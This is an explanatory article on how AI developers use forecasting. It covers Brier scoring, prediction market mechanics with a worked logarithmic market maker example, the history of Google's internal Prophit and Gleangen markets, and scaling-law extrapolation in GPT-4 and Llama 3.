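# How AI developers use forecasting and prediction markets

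## What are forecasts and prediction markets, and how is their accuracy judged?

AI developers, the companies that build systems such as chatbots and coding agents, use forecasts to plan for technology that does not exist yet. They order computing power well before they need it, estimate how capable the next model will be, and decide what safeguards to have ready when it arrives. Some, including Google, have run betting markets among their staff. Some extrapolate from small models to large ones, and several publish dates by which they expect very advanced AI. Members of the public also bet on the companies. The forecasting methods are older than the AI industry and come mostly from weather forecasting, economics and the study of elections.

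### What counts as a forecast

A forecast specifies an event, a date and a probability, and includes resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the event happened. For example, "There is a 30% chance that the airport gauge records rain tomorrow" is a forecast. The statement "AGI is near" is too vague to be one, and someone who makes it can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. It contains no probability, "near" could mean two years or twenty, and researchers disagree about what would qualify as AGI (artificial general intelligence), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental work.

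The question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asks for the date of the first single system that can do four things. It must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell machine from human) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize contest. It must score 90% or more on a test of common-sense reading. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. And it must learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play. Either a demonstration or a credible statement by the developer settles the question. If people disagree about the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author vote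 on it.

A prediction about that can be wrong. The four conditions may not capture what people mean by AGI, though, since a system could meet them all and still be useless at most office jobs. The question now has a more modest title, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. In 2025 the median answer from 1,516 forecasters was November 2027, meaning a 50% chance by that date, with a quarter of the probability falling after June 2032. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a stricter Metaculus question, whose requirements include a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. A headline about "the forecast for AGI" could refer to either question.

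### Scoring a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. For a yes/no event, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Analysts average the scores over many questions, and lower is better. Forecasters who know nothing about the events can score exactly 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so those who average above 0.25 would have done better to do the same.

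(Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, which doubles every figure and makes the worst possible score 2. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, still use the doubled scale, so it pays to check before comparing numbers from different places.)

Forecasters can expect their best result on this score when they report the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 100% or hedging to 60% worsens it to 0.20. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

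Calibration is a separate idea. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier's own example shows why calibration isn't enough. In a set of ten forecasts, it rained on three occasions. A forecaster who said "30%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. That forecaster would score 0.21 on the modern scale. The actual forecasts, which gave high probabilities on some occasions and low ones on others, scored better, at about 0.10. The best forecasts are calibrated and also differ greatly from the average when the evidence allows it.

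Both measures need many events to be informative. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) scored eight forecasters day by day on the 2024 US presidential race. Four betting markets without tight limits on stakes scored better (0.166 to 0.185) than three leading models built on opinion polls (0.241 to 0.252). But the national race is a single event, so this gap isn't decisive. A market that held Donald Trump's chances at a steady 59% would have scored about 0.17 because he won. Had he lost, it would have scored about 0.35, and the models, which stayed near 50%, would have done better. Crane and Strumpf also found the markets ahead in the battleground states, but states tend to swing together, so they add less evidence than their number suggests.

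### How trades become a probability

A prediction market replaces the score with money or points. Traders buy and sell contracts, called event contracts in American law, that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if avian flu is confirmed in the United States before March 31, 2011. If the contract trades at 30 cents, someone who puts the chance at 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract and buys, which pushes the price up, while someone who puts it at 20% sells. Trading slows once nobody expects enough profit from moving the price further, and observers read a final price of 35 cents as a 35% chance.

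Reading a market price as a probability is an approximation. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, showed that a price gives only partial information about traders' average belief. If every trader stakes the same sum on whichever side looks underpriced, the price settles at 60 cents when 60% of traders think the event is more than 60% likely, whether those traders think it is 61% likely or 99% likely. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* finds that, across a broad class of models, the price is still usually close to the average belief, though how close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely they disagree.

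*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest venues covered here, to compare prices with how often the events happened. Political prices were too close to 50%. On Le's fitted curve, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week before its end corresponded to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices in the last hours of a contract were too extreme. On average, the bias toward 50% was strongest for contracts with more than a month to run, which matters for anyone reading a price on where AI will be in several years.

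### A worked example

Traders need someone to trade with, so a question that interests only a dozen people may not attract any trades. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes the economist Robin Hanson's solution, in which people take turns revising a shared probability under a proper scoring rule. The first person states a probability. Anyone may then replace it, provided they accept the score due on the new number and pay the score due on the old one. People therefore gain if they improve the estimate and lose if they make it worse. In Hanson's preferred version, the score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, multiplied by a constant, b.

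Traders normally see shares instead of scores. A program called an automated market maker sells "yes" shares, each of which pays 1 point if the event happens. Let q be the number of "yes" shares it has sold so far. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) gives the formulas, which for a starting price of 50% become:

C(q) = b × ln(e^(q/b) + 1)

price = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

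A buyer pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. If b is 100, C is 69.3 before any trade. Buying 50 shares raises C to 97.4, so the buyer pays 28.1 points, or about 0.56 a share, and the price rises to 62.2%. Those shares pay 50 points if the event happens, which leaves the buyer 21.9 points ahead, and nothing otherwise, which leaves the buyer down 28.1. Another 50 shares would cost 33.9 points, because each share bought raises the price, and the price would then be 73%.

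The buyer in this example has good reason to stop at 62.2% only if that is his own estimate of the probability. He expects to profit from each further share until the price reaches his estimate, and to lose money on any he buys after that. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) states that the trader must be indifferent to risk and care only about the payoff from the current round. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who expects to return can bluff by pushing the price the wrong way, then profit later from the people who followed.

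The constant b controls how far a trade moves the price. With b at 20, the same 50 shares would move it from 50% to 92%, and with b at 1,000, to just over 51%. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". The constant also limits how much the sponsor can lose through the market maker. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the maximum loss is b × ln 2, or 69.3 points in this example, reached when traders push the price all the way to the right answer. A company that wants the answer may accept that loss, and the limit stays the same however many people trade.

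An order-book market, the design that stock exchanges and Kalshi use, has no such sponsor. A trader posts an offer to buy "yes" at 60 cents and waits for someone to take the other side. The exchange matches the two and carries no risk itself. This works well when thousands of people want to trade. With few traders, offers can sit unanswered, and a careful trader might also worry that the only person willing to bet against him knows more than he does. In a randomized experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues found that Hanson's market maker produced more accurate forecasts than an order book, especially on questions with little activity. Crane and Strumpf report a consistent result for 24 House of Representatives races in which Kalshi's contracts drew less than $250,000 in total. The exchange scored 0.241 on these races, worse than a poll-based model's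 0.192.

### Tournaments, surveys and trend lines

In a forecasting tournament, participants submit probabilities instead of trading, revise them as news arrives, and receive Brier scores. The organizer then combines their forecasts, usually giving more weight to recent ones and to people with good records.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to forecast 261 geopolitical events in either a prediction market or a forecasting tournament. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the tournament forecasts, but less accurate than team forecasts that the researchers had weighted and adjusted statistically. The tournament's advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions. These markets used order books. When Atanasov and colleagues compared team tournaments with markets that used Hanson's market maker,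 the two were equally accurate.

Who took part affected accuracy more than the format did. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting contests sponsored by US intelligence, identified the top 2% of its forecasters each season and called them superforecasters. In the comparison by Atanasov and colleagues, small groups of superforecasters beat crowds three times their size in both markets and tournaments. But an organizer needs hundreds of questions that resolve soon enough to build a track record to find such people, so a contest about the year 2040 cannot identify its best forecasters until then.

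A prediction market needs someone who has relevant information and a reason to trade on it, and it needs either other traders or a subsidy. The traders do not have to resemble the public. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30. But Crane and Strumpf, using data that Kalshi supplied, found that people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume and that their bets bore no relation to the politics of their home areas. A market must also have an outcome that someone can check afterwards. Chen and Pennock give human extinction as an example of a question that does not meet this requirement, although it is among the things people most want to forecast about AI.

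An expert survey can ask people with relevant knowledge about any event, even extinction. Respondents typically answer once and have nothing at stake, and often their answers are never scored. The results depend on precise wording and on a sample that isn't mostly enthusiasts or critics. Even then, experts may disagree widely. Metaculus cites one survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, while a fifth didn't expect even odds until 2100 or later. Expertise also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues summarize earlier research that found little relation between accuracy and education, experience or eminence. When researchers have been able to compare surveys with markets, the difference in accuracy has been modest. *Predicting replicability* (2021) examined forecasts of whether 103 scientific findings would hold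 up when other teams repeated the studies. Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and surveys 66%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

An analyst can also forecast without a crowd by extrapolating a trend, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. The best-known example in the AI industry is scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error to the computing power and data used to train it. Extrapolation requires a reasonably long series of measurements taken in the same way, and some reason to think that whatever drove the trend will continue. It produces a single number, so the analyst has to add a margin of error to get a probability. Election models have a similar weakness. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) explains that a model is limited to a fixed method and preselected variables, while forecasting crowds can take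 in news that the model's builder never planned for. Where there is little historical data, forecasters may have only human judgment to rely on.

### The public venues

Metaculus collects forecasts of probabilities and dates without trading, and rewards forecasters with points and a track record. Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Kalshi is an American exchange, supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, where people trade event contracts for dollars. Polymarket also takes real money, but runs on a blockchain and lets people around the world trade under pseudonyms. Trading on sport accounts for most of the growth of Kalshi and Polymarket. *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (Radde, 2026) attributes most of that summer's doubling to sport.

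## Have prediction markets worked inside Google and Anthropic?

A company can also run a prediction market only for its employees. Employees who know a project is running late often work several levels below the managers who could act on it, and they may not want to break the news. A market gives them a small reward for betting on what they know. Google has tried this twice, and Anthropic had started its own market by 2024. Google's traders forecast fairly well, but there is little evidence that their forecasts changed what the company did. Anthropic does not appear to have published any results.

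Dan Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024) is the fullest history of the Google markets. Schwarz built one of the two markets and now runs a forecasting company, so he isn't neutral, but he is candid about his own mistakes. Economists have also studied the trading records of the earlier market.

### Prophit

Bo Cowgill, then a Google employee and now an economist, launched the prediction market Prophit with a few engineers in April 2005. Every quarter, participants received the same amount of play money, called Goobles, and traded contracts with one another through an order book. At the end of the quarter, they exchanged their Goobles for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 in prizes, or roughly $25 to $100 for each active trader. Each additional Gooble was worth the same in the raffle, so traders had less reason to gamble on long shots than if a single prize had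 gone to the top trader.

About a third of the questions were for fun, such as how good the next Star Wars film would be. Many of the rest concerned Google's measurable quarterly goals, such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would launch on time. The markets covered over 60% of those goals, and the prices appeared on the home page of Google's internal website. Schwarz writes that about 20% of employees placed a bet within three years. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) counted 1,463 people who had made at least one trade by September 2007, equal to about a quarter of Google's workforce at the end of 2005 and a seventh of its workforce at the end of 2006.

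Prophit may have influenced one decision. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive to lead a new team, and traders gave it a very low chance of succeeding. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) quotes another executive, who told a company-wide meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". He said that management had looked into the problem, adjusted its plans for the team and made hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

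Management already knew that it had missed the target six times, so the low price can't have been the only reason to act. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to measure whether markets affected how many goals Google met, by randomly choosing which goals would have a market and comparing them with the rest. They dropped the idea after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals for the experiment to detect any plausible effect.

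Google had always meant Prophit to become a public product, and this plan eventually ended it. Online gambling was mostly illegal in the United States and the rules varied by state, so Google wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which now regulates Kalshi, to oversee prediction markets and permit them. The CFTC invited public comments in 2008. Google hired a lobbying firm, made a joint proposal with Yahoo and Microsoft, and sent Cowgill and a colleague to Washington in March 2010.

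By then, many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on poorly supervised financial products, and in July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened regulation. The talks stalled, and it became hard to get engineers for the project. An attempt to reuse the software in a social network for Chinese users also failed, and most of the founders moved on. The last markets paid out in mid-2011, though nobody had shut Prophit down for being inaccurate. Cowgill wrote to the group the next year that they "should have treated the internal instance as a product in its own right".

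### How accurate were the forecasts?

Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz analyzed 270 questions and 70,706 trades from Prophit's first two and a half years. Prices were well calibrated overall, but traders were too optimistic about Google, overpricing contracts on outcomes good for the company by about 10 percentage points. The error was larger on questions with only two answers. Counting each trade equally, the better outcome for Google on these questions traded at 46% on average but happened about 20% of the time.

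This optimism came almost entirely from questions whose outcomes employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Forecasts of demand for Google's products did not show it. New employees were more optimistic than others, and the bias grew by about 4 percentage points after a day when Google's share price rose 2%. The researchers thought an unforeseeable run of bad luck at Google was unlikely to explain the bias, because the share price more than tripled during the period.

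Some employees may have been trying to make their own projects look healthy. Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that people working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. But this group made only about 10% of the trades, and experienced engineers at headquarters tended to bet the other way and profit. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period.

Employees who sat near each other also made similar bets. If a colleague 10 feet away was betting on an outcome, an employee was 12 to 20% more likely to be the buyer in a trade on it. People on different floors of a building agreed no more than people in different cities. Google moved its American employees to new desks about every 90 days, which allowed Cowgill and colleagues to check whether like-minded people had simply ended up together. Employees' bets resembled those of their current and recent neighbors, but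 bore little relation to those of people they would sit beside three months later. Talking to neighbors therefore seems to have shaped their opinions, and a crowd of 1,463 traders contained fewer than 1,463 independent views. (One employee also wrote a trading robot that took part in about half of all trades.)

A company may not need even a well-calibrated market, because its existing forecasters might do just as well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz compared markets with existing forecasters at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a conglomerate whose businesses include oil refining and chemicals. They scored both by average squared error, which the Brier score also uses, but mostly on forecasts of quantities such as weekly sales.

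| Company | What employees forecast | Benchmark | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Weekly sales of six vehicle lines | Ford's official expert forecast | 26% |
| Google | Demand for its products | Ranges set by product managers | 27% |
| Koch | Economic figures, in ranges | Ranges set by an in-house expert | 8% |
| Koch | Economic figures, above or below a threshold | Threshold set by an in-house expert | 9% |

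*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of the study, describes the improvement as "as much as a 25% reduction". That figure is the top of the range, though people often repeat it without the "as much as". The 2013 draft shows a gain of less than 10% at Koch, which the published version calls "Firm X".

The benchmarks also differ in quality. Neither Google nor Koch had a formal forecast to compare its market with. To write a question about Gmail, Prophit's organizers asked the Gmail product manager to divide the possible numbers of users into ranges that seemed equally likely, and the researchers treated the middle of those ranges as the manager's forecast. The manager was helping colleagues set up a game and probably didn't put much work into the ranges.

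Ford, by contrast, used its experts' forecasts to plan purchasing and production, which makes it the most meaningful test. It is also the smallest, with 78 forecasts over 13 weeks. If the market and the experts had been equally accurate, a gap in accuracy as large as the one observed would still have appeared about one time in ten. The best statistical combination of the two also gave the experts considerable weight (0.38, against 0.67 for the market), so they knew things that the traders had missed. Ford would have done better to combine the two sets of forecasts than to replace its experts with the market.

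Ford ran another set of markets on whether focus groups would like possible new features at a given price, and these predicted poorly. Contracts trading below 70 cents were heavily overpriced, because employees didn't foresee that features with lukewarm support inside Ford would fail with the focus groups. Ford nevertheless announced in 2011 that the trading had led it to decide against an in-car vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bike carrier. That may have been sensible, since prices were usually too high and a feature with a low price was probably even less popular than its price implied.

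Koch had the best-calibrated markets. The organizer invited 58 employees with relevant expertise, and 57 took part. They traded an average of 220 times each over almost five years, for no prize except recognition. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* argues that company trials have been too small, since more bettors make a market more accurate. Koch's results suggest that a few dozen well-chosen people can be enough, at least for its questions, which were about events outside the company, such as commodity prices and unemployment.

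Cowgill helped create Prophit and later received research support from Google, so these studies aren't fully independent either. But the researchers found that Google's employees were too optimistic, which isn't flattering to the company or the market, and they openly reported the weak result at Ford.

### Gleangen

Schwarz joined Google in 2014, read Prophit's old code and emails, and wanted to build a successor designed from the start to inform decisions. Cowgill and two others who had worked on or advised Prophit told him they had reservations. He launched Gleangen anyway in April 2020, a month after the company sent its employees home because of COVID-19. Thousands of people bet on when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive. Schwarz says traders gave high probabilities to new pandemic policies several times long before Google adopted them, although he doesn't say how often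 the traders were wrong.

It was harder to interest employees in questions about Google's business. Schwarz wrote, forecast and resolved over a thousand of them in 18 months while working another job, and spent one weekend hanging flyers in every bathroom he could get into. Google still officially let employees spend a day a week on their own projects, as Prophit's founders had done, but none of Schwarz's three managers approved the time. By late 2022, about 15,000 people had placed a bet, ten times Prophit's total but only 8% of a much larger workforce. Just over 1,000 traded in a typical month.

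There is no study of Gleangen's accuracy comparable to those of Prophit. Schwarz reports finding the same optimism and the same agreement between neighbors. In 2024, researchers tested a Google language model against Gleangen's bettors and found the bettors more accurate. The market continued after Schwarz left in October 2022. Google's behavioral economics team had taken it over and, in August 2024, was still trying to make the forecasts useful to senior management.

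### The LLM Forecasting Contest

By early 2022, Schwarz had concluded that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, were the most important challenge Google faced. He and the leaders of the team building LaMDA, Google's conversational model, planned the LLM Forecasting Contest, a set of markets with extra prizes. Some questions were about technical milestones, such as the next LaMDA model's parameter count, a rough measure of its size. Others were about products, such as whether Google would build a language model into Gmail by spring 2023.

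Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives scrambled to respond. According to Schwarz, employees who had worked on LLMs or used LaMDA were much less surprised than management. Google therefore had employees who understood what was coming and could have said so in its market, but the contest had asked them about Google's own plans. Executives could learn those plans by asking the Gmail team, and could change them if they wished. They had no comparable way to learn what OpenAI and Microsoft would do. Schwarz thinks the contest should have asked whether Microsoft would put a language model into Outlook by spring 2023, and how many parameters the next GPT model would have.

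He concludes from this that companies should use internal markets to forecast their competitors. Questions about competitors don't require anyone to share confidential data, and no manager looks bad if the forecast is gloomy. Employees also can't change the result by working harder or delaying a launch. The older studies give him some support, since the optimism in Google's markets was concentrated in projects its employees controlled, and Koch's markets on outside events showed almost no bias.

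It is much less clear that better questions would have prepared Google for ChatGPT. Employees who weren't surprised afterwards might still have given poor odds beforehand, and nobody recorded their predictions at the time. One of Schwarz's examples, a question about the size of GPT-4, would not have worked because OpenAI never disclosed the size, so there was no official answer to settle the bets. A question about Outlook would not have warned anyone that a free chatbot would become popular within weeks. Someone would have had to think of that possibility and write a question about it. Schwarz had also left Google the month before ChatGPT came out, so he did not see the executives' reaction from inside.

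A company could also get forecasts about its competitors from outside. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, recommends public platforms or professional forecasters for questions that don't need much inside knowledge. It estimates that a tournament or a large set of questions on Metaculus would cost $1,000 to $5,000. In 2022, though, Google's engineers probably understood better than most outsiders how quickly a rival could build a product on a language model. An internal market would also have kept Google's interest in the question private.

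### Why accurate markets lose support

Some companies don't want information to spread. Before Gleangen, Schwarz worked at Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, where engineers disagreed widely about which projects would make the cars safer. He built a small market where they could forecast the company's safety measures. He hoped it would expose unrealistic goals early, as Prophit had with the executive search. In 2015, for example, Google's co-founder Larry Page challenged the team to provide 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year, but by 2020 Waymo was still providing only 50 to 200.

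Schwarz showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice president said the forecasts would help the company's divisions communicate, but added that his own division was trying to restrict such information. Waymo had become more secretive after accusing a former engineer of stealing its technology. No manager backed the market, and Schwarz left within a year of joining.

Google was unusually open with its staff when Prophit began, but it ran no questions on the goals most relevant to its share price, such as revenue from advertising auctions. An accurate forecast of those would have been inside information, and Google would have had to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Frontier developers have a similar problem with questions about the results of a training run or the date of a release, because a leak could help a competitor.

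Managers may also have no use for a more accurate forecast. After returning to Google, Schwarz worked on the forecasts the company uses to decide how many computers and how much land and power to buy for its data centers. If the forecasts are too high, Google can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and if they are too low, its main products can run short of computing power. Few problems seem better suited to a prediction market, and most of the managers in charge agreed that Gleangen would improve the forecasts.

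They still didn't adopt it. Hundreds of people in many teams produced or used these forecasts, and the company judged managers on whether the process was transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, so more accurate forecasts would have done little for them personally. The process also settled which parts of Google would get scarce resources, and a market could have upset those arrangements. Cowgill had advised Schwarz to treat each division like a business customer, find out what it needed and build around that. Schwarz admits that he didn't do this well enough and had "a somewhat utopian view of the value of information".

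Sometimes the forecast itself is unwelcome. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after traders predicted trouble with a project, and one of those projects later became a well-known public failure. They can't name the companies, so others can't check the cases. A manager who expects to miss a target may not want a record of the odds. Managers may also have a better reason to close a market: if they already know about the problem, the market may only spread the bad news among staff, whose optimism might be helping them work.

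Markets also cost companies more than the prizes. Yagudin and colleagues estimate that the time Google's employees spent trading was worth about $1.5 million in wages, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. Ten quarters of Prophit's raffle cost only $100,000. They also consider a single question that takes 20 employees one to four hours each, which comes to between $1,000 and $40,000 at wages of $50 to $500 an hour. That would be a small expense if the forecast prevented an unnecessary data center, but the money would be wasted if nobody used the forecast.

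Researchers disagree about which of these obstacles matters most. Robin Hanson, who designed the automated market maker, blames office politics. He argues that people on a hiring committee often want the candidate who will help their own faction, and a market on who would be best for the company would get in their way. Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the Upstart report, finds this less convincing because companies readily buy statistical software to forecast sales and supplies. If managers simply disliked honest forecasts, they should dislike that software too. He thinks the more likely explanation is that markets take a lot of effort, add little accuracy and suit few questions. He also argues that Google and Microsoft would have kept using them if they had been worth the trouble.

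His co-author Misha Yagudin replied that companies ignore plenty of good management techniques, so their lack of interest proves little. He still advised Upstart against a company-wide market because it might hurt morale, but thought small markets among engineers could work. The third author, Eli Lifland, was unsure and suggested starting with cheaper methods. All three were more confident that companies abandon prediction markets than about why.

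The data-center case fits Sempere's explanation only partly, because the managers believed the market would be more accurate but still had no reason to want it. Software can fail for the same reason, but software vendors have salespeople to find out what customers want. Most internal markets have instead depended on a few enthusiasts. Hewlett-Packard's market forecast printer sales better than the company's own forecasts did, but it seems to have ended when the collaboration with outside academics ended. Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who are more positive about accuracy than the Upstart report, also conclude that the main question for a company is whether its managers will like the consequences of sharing information so widely.

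### Anthropic and the other AI developers

Anthropic may have tried to avoid Google's mistake. In June 2024, Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced at Manifest, a forecasting festival in California, that the company had launched an internal prediction market. Schwarz reports the announcement in a single sentence, quoting a "focus on decision-makers". This resembles Cowgill's advice to begin with the people who will use the answers, but the phrase could mean that senior staff choose the questions, trade in the market, or only see the prices.

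Anthropic does not appear to have said how many people trade on the market, what they bet on, how accurate they have been or whether the market still exists. There is no known example of a decision that the market influenced. The program for Manifest also lists a talk by Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, on how the company's safety policy can help people anticipate the risks of advanced AI. The talk shows that Anthropic was interested in forecasting at the time, but it doesn't show that the market worked.

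Microsoft is the only other major AI developer with a documented history of internal markets, and that history predates its work with OpenAI. Cowgill and Zitzewitz list it among companies where employees bet on whether projects would finish on time. Yagudin and colleagues describe an internal Microsoft document reporting that markets were useful for predicting schedules and reviews of the company's products. They considered the document more honest about the drawbacks of markets than the academic literature. They do not report any Microsoft markets on AI.

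Neither their report nor Schwarz's history mentions an internal market at OpenAI, Meta or xAI, and none of the three companies has a documented one. One could exist without outsiders knowing, since a company has little reason to publicize its employees' doubts about its deadlines.

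## Can a developer predict what a model will do before it is trained or released?

AI developers can also forecast from measurements instead of people's opinions. They train a series of small models, measure how performance improves with size, and extrapolate to a larger model that would cost far more to build. This method predicts a large model's average error well. It is less reliable for scores on particular tests, and it gives little warning of abilities that no small model has. More recently, Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to forecast how often a finished model will misbehave once the public is using it.

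### Extrapolating from small models

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly, the next token, which can be part of a word). Developers measure how well it predicts with a number called the loss. If the model gave a probability of p to the word that came next, the loss on that word is −ln p, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39. The developer averages the loss over a large body of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

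Loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe a pattern with only tiny deviations across several orders of magnitude of computing power, data and model size. A scaling law turns this pattern into a formula, commonly:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word of a text. To make a forecast, the developer trains several small models by the same method, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and enters the compute planned for the large model into the formula.

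In this example with invented numbers, a developer trains four models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of compute and plans a run of 10 million units. The table shows the four losses and three curves fitted to them. Each curve assumes a different c and uses the values of a and b that fit best.

| Compute | Measured loss | Curve with c = 0.8 | Curve with c = 1.0 | Curve with c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
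| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3.01 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.59 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.27 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 10,000,000 | not yet trained | 1.34 | 1.40 | 1.47 |

All three curves match the small runs to within 0.01, and random variation between runs could easily hide a difference that small. The small differences between their forecasts for the large model represent a lot of compute. If the middle curve is right, the developer could reach a loss of 1.47 with less than a fifth of the planned budget. Someone who believed that c was 1.2 would therefore badly underestimate what the rest of the money would buy. Neighboring curves differ by 0.03 to 0.04 at 100,000 units, so a fifth run of that size would help tell them apart, but it would cost 100 times as much as the largest run so far.

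### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI fitted the formula to much smaller models and used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss matched it almost exactly. OpenAI says the small models used "at most 10,000x less compute", which could describe either the largest or the smallest of them. Elsewhere in the report, it says they used no more than 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute.

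OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions. This pass rate is easier to interpret than the loss. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It assumed that within each group, the average of −ln(pass rate) would shrink as a power of compute, much as the loss does. It recorded its predictions before training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and OpenAI says the others were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

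This method does not work for tasks that the small models never solve, which are the ones a developer worried about safety mostly wants to know about. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and a very low one takes very many attempts to measure, so OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the series solved at least once.

Outsiders also can't check much of this. OpenAI showed the results in charts, without error figures, and withheld GPT-4's training compute, citing competition and safety. It said it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins" and hoped other developers would do the same. Public registration would stop a developer from announcing only the forecasts that came true. OpenAI has since registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, but it had already trained that model.

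### From loss to test scores

A customer wants to know whether a model can answer science questions, which the loss doesn't show. Meta tried to predict this for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a two-step forecast of the model's performance on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school multiple-choice science questions.

Meta first trained small models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 operations for each. It measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answers and fitted a straight line relating the negative logarithm of that probability to compute. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the same quantity to accuracy. Accuracy stays near chance while a model assigns little probability to the correct answers, then climbs and levels off. Meta could then use the line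 and the curve together to predict a score from planned compute.

The final model used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the final score, but gives no number for the error and shows the result for this one test. The second step also relied on Meta's older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small models and helped determine the shape of the curve. A developer would have no such data for an ability that no existing model has.

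Meta used small models to help choose the size of its large model. Their results suggested that the best use of its compute was a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens of text, and Meta settled on 405 billion parameters. To choose the mixture of training data, it trained several small models on each candidate mixture and predicted how a large model would perform if trained on it.

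Other attempts to predict test scores have had mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that scores closely followed the expected trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly unimportant changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they also depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong answer, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a smaller model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and a larger model gives it 40%. The larger model gets the question right if the three wrong answers share the remaining 60% equally, but gets it wrong if one of them has 45%. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how probability will be divided among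 the wrong answers, and the loss contains little information about that.

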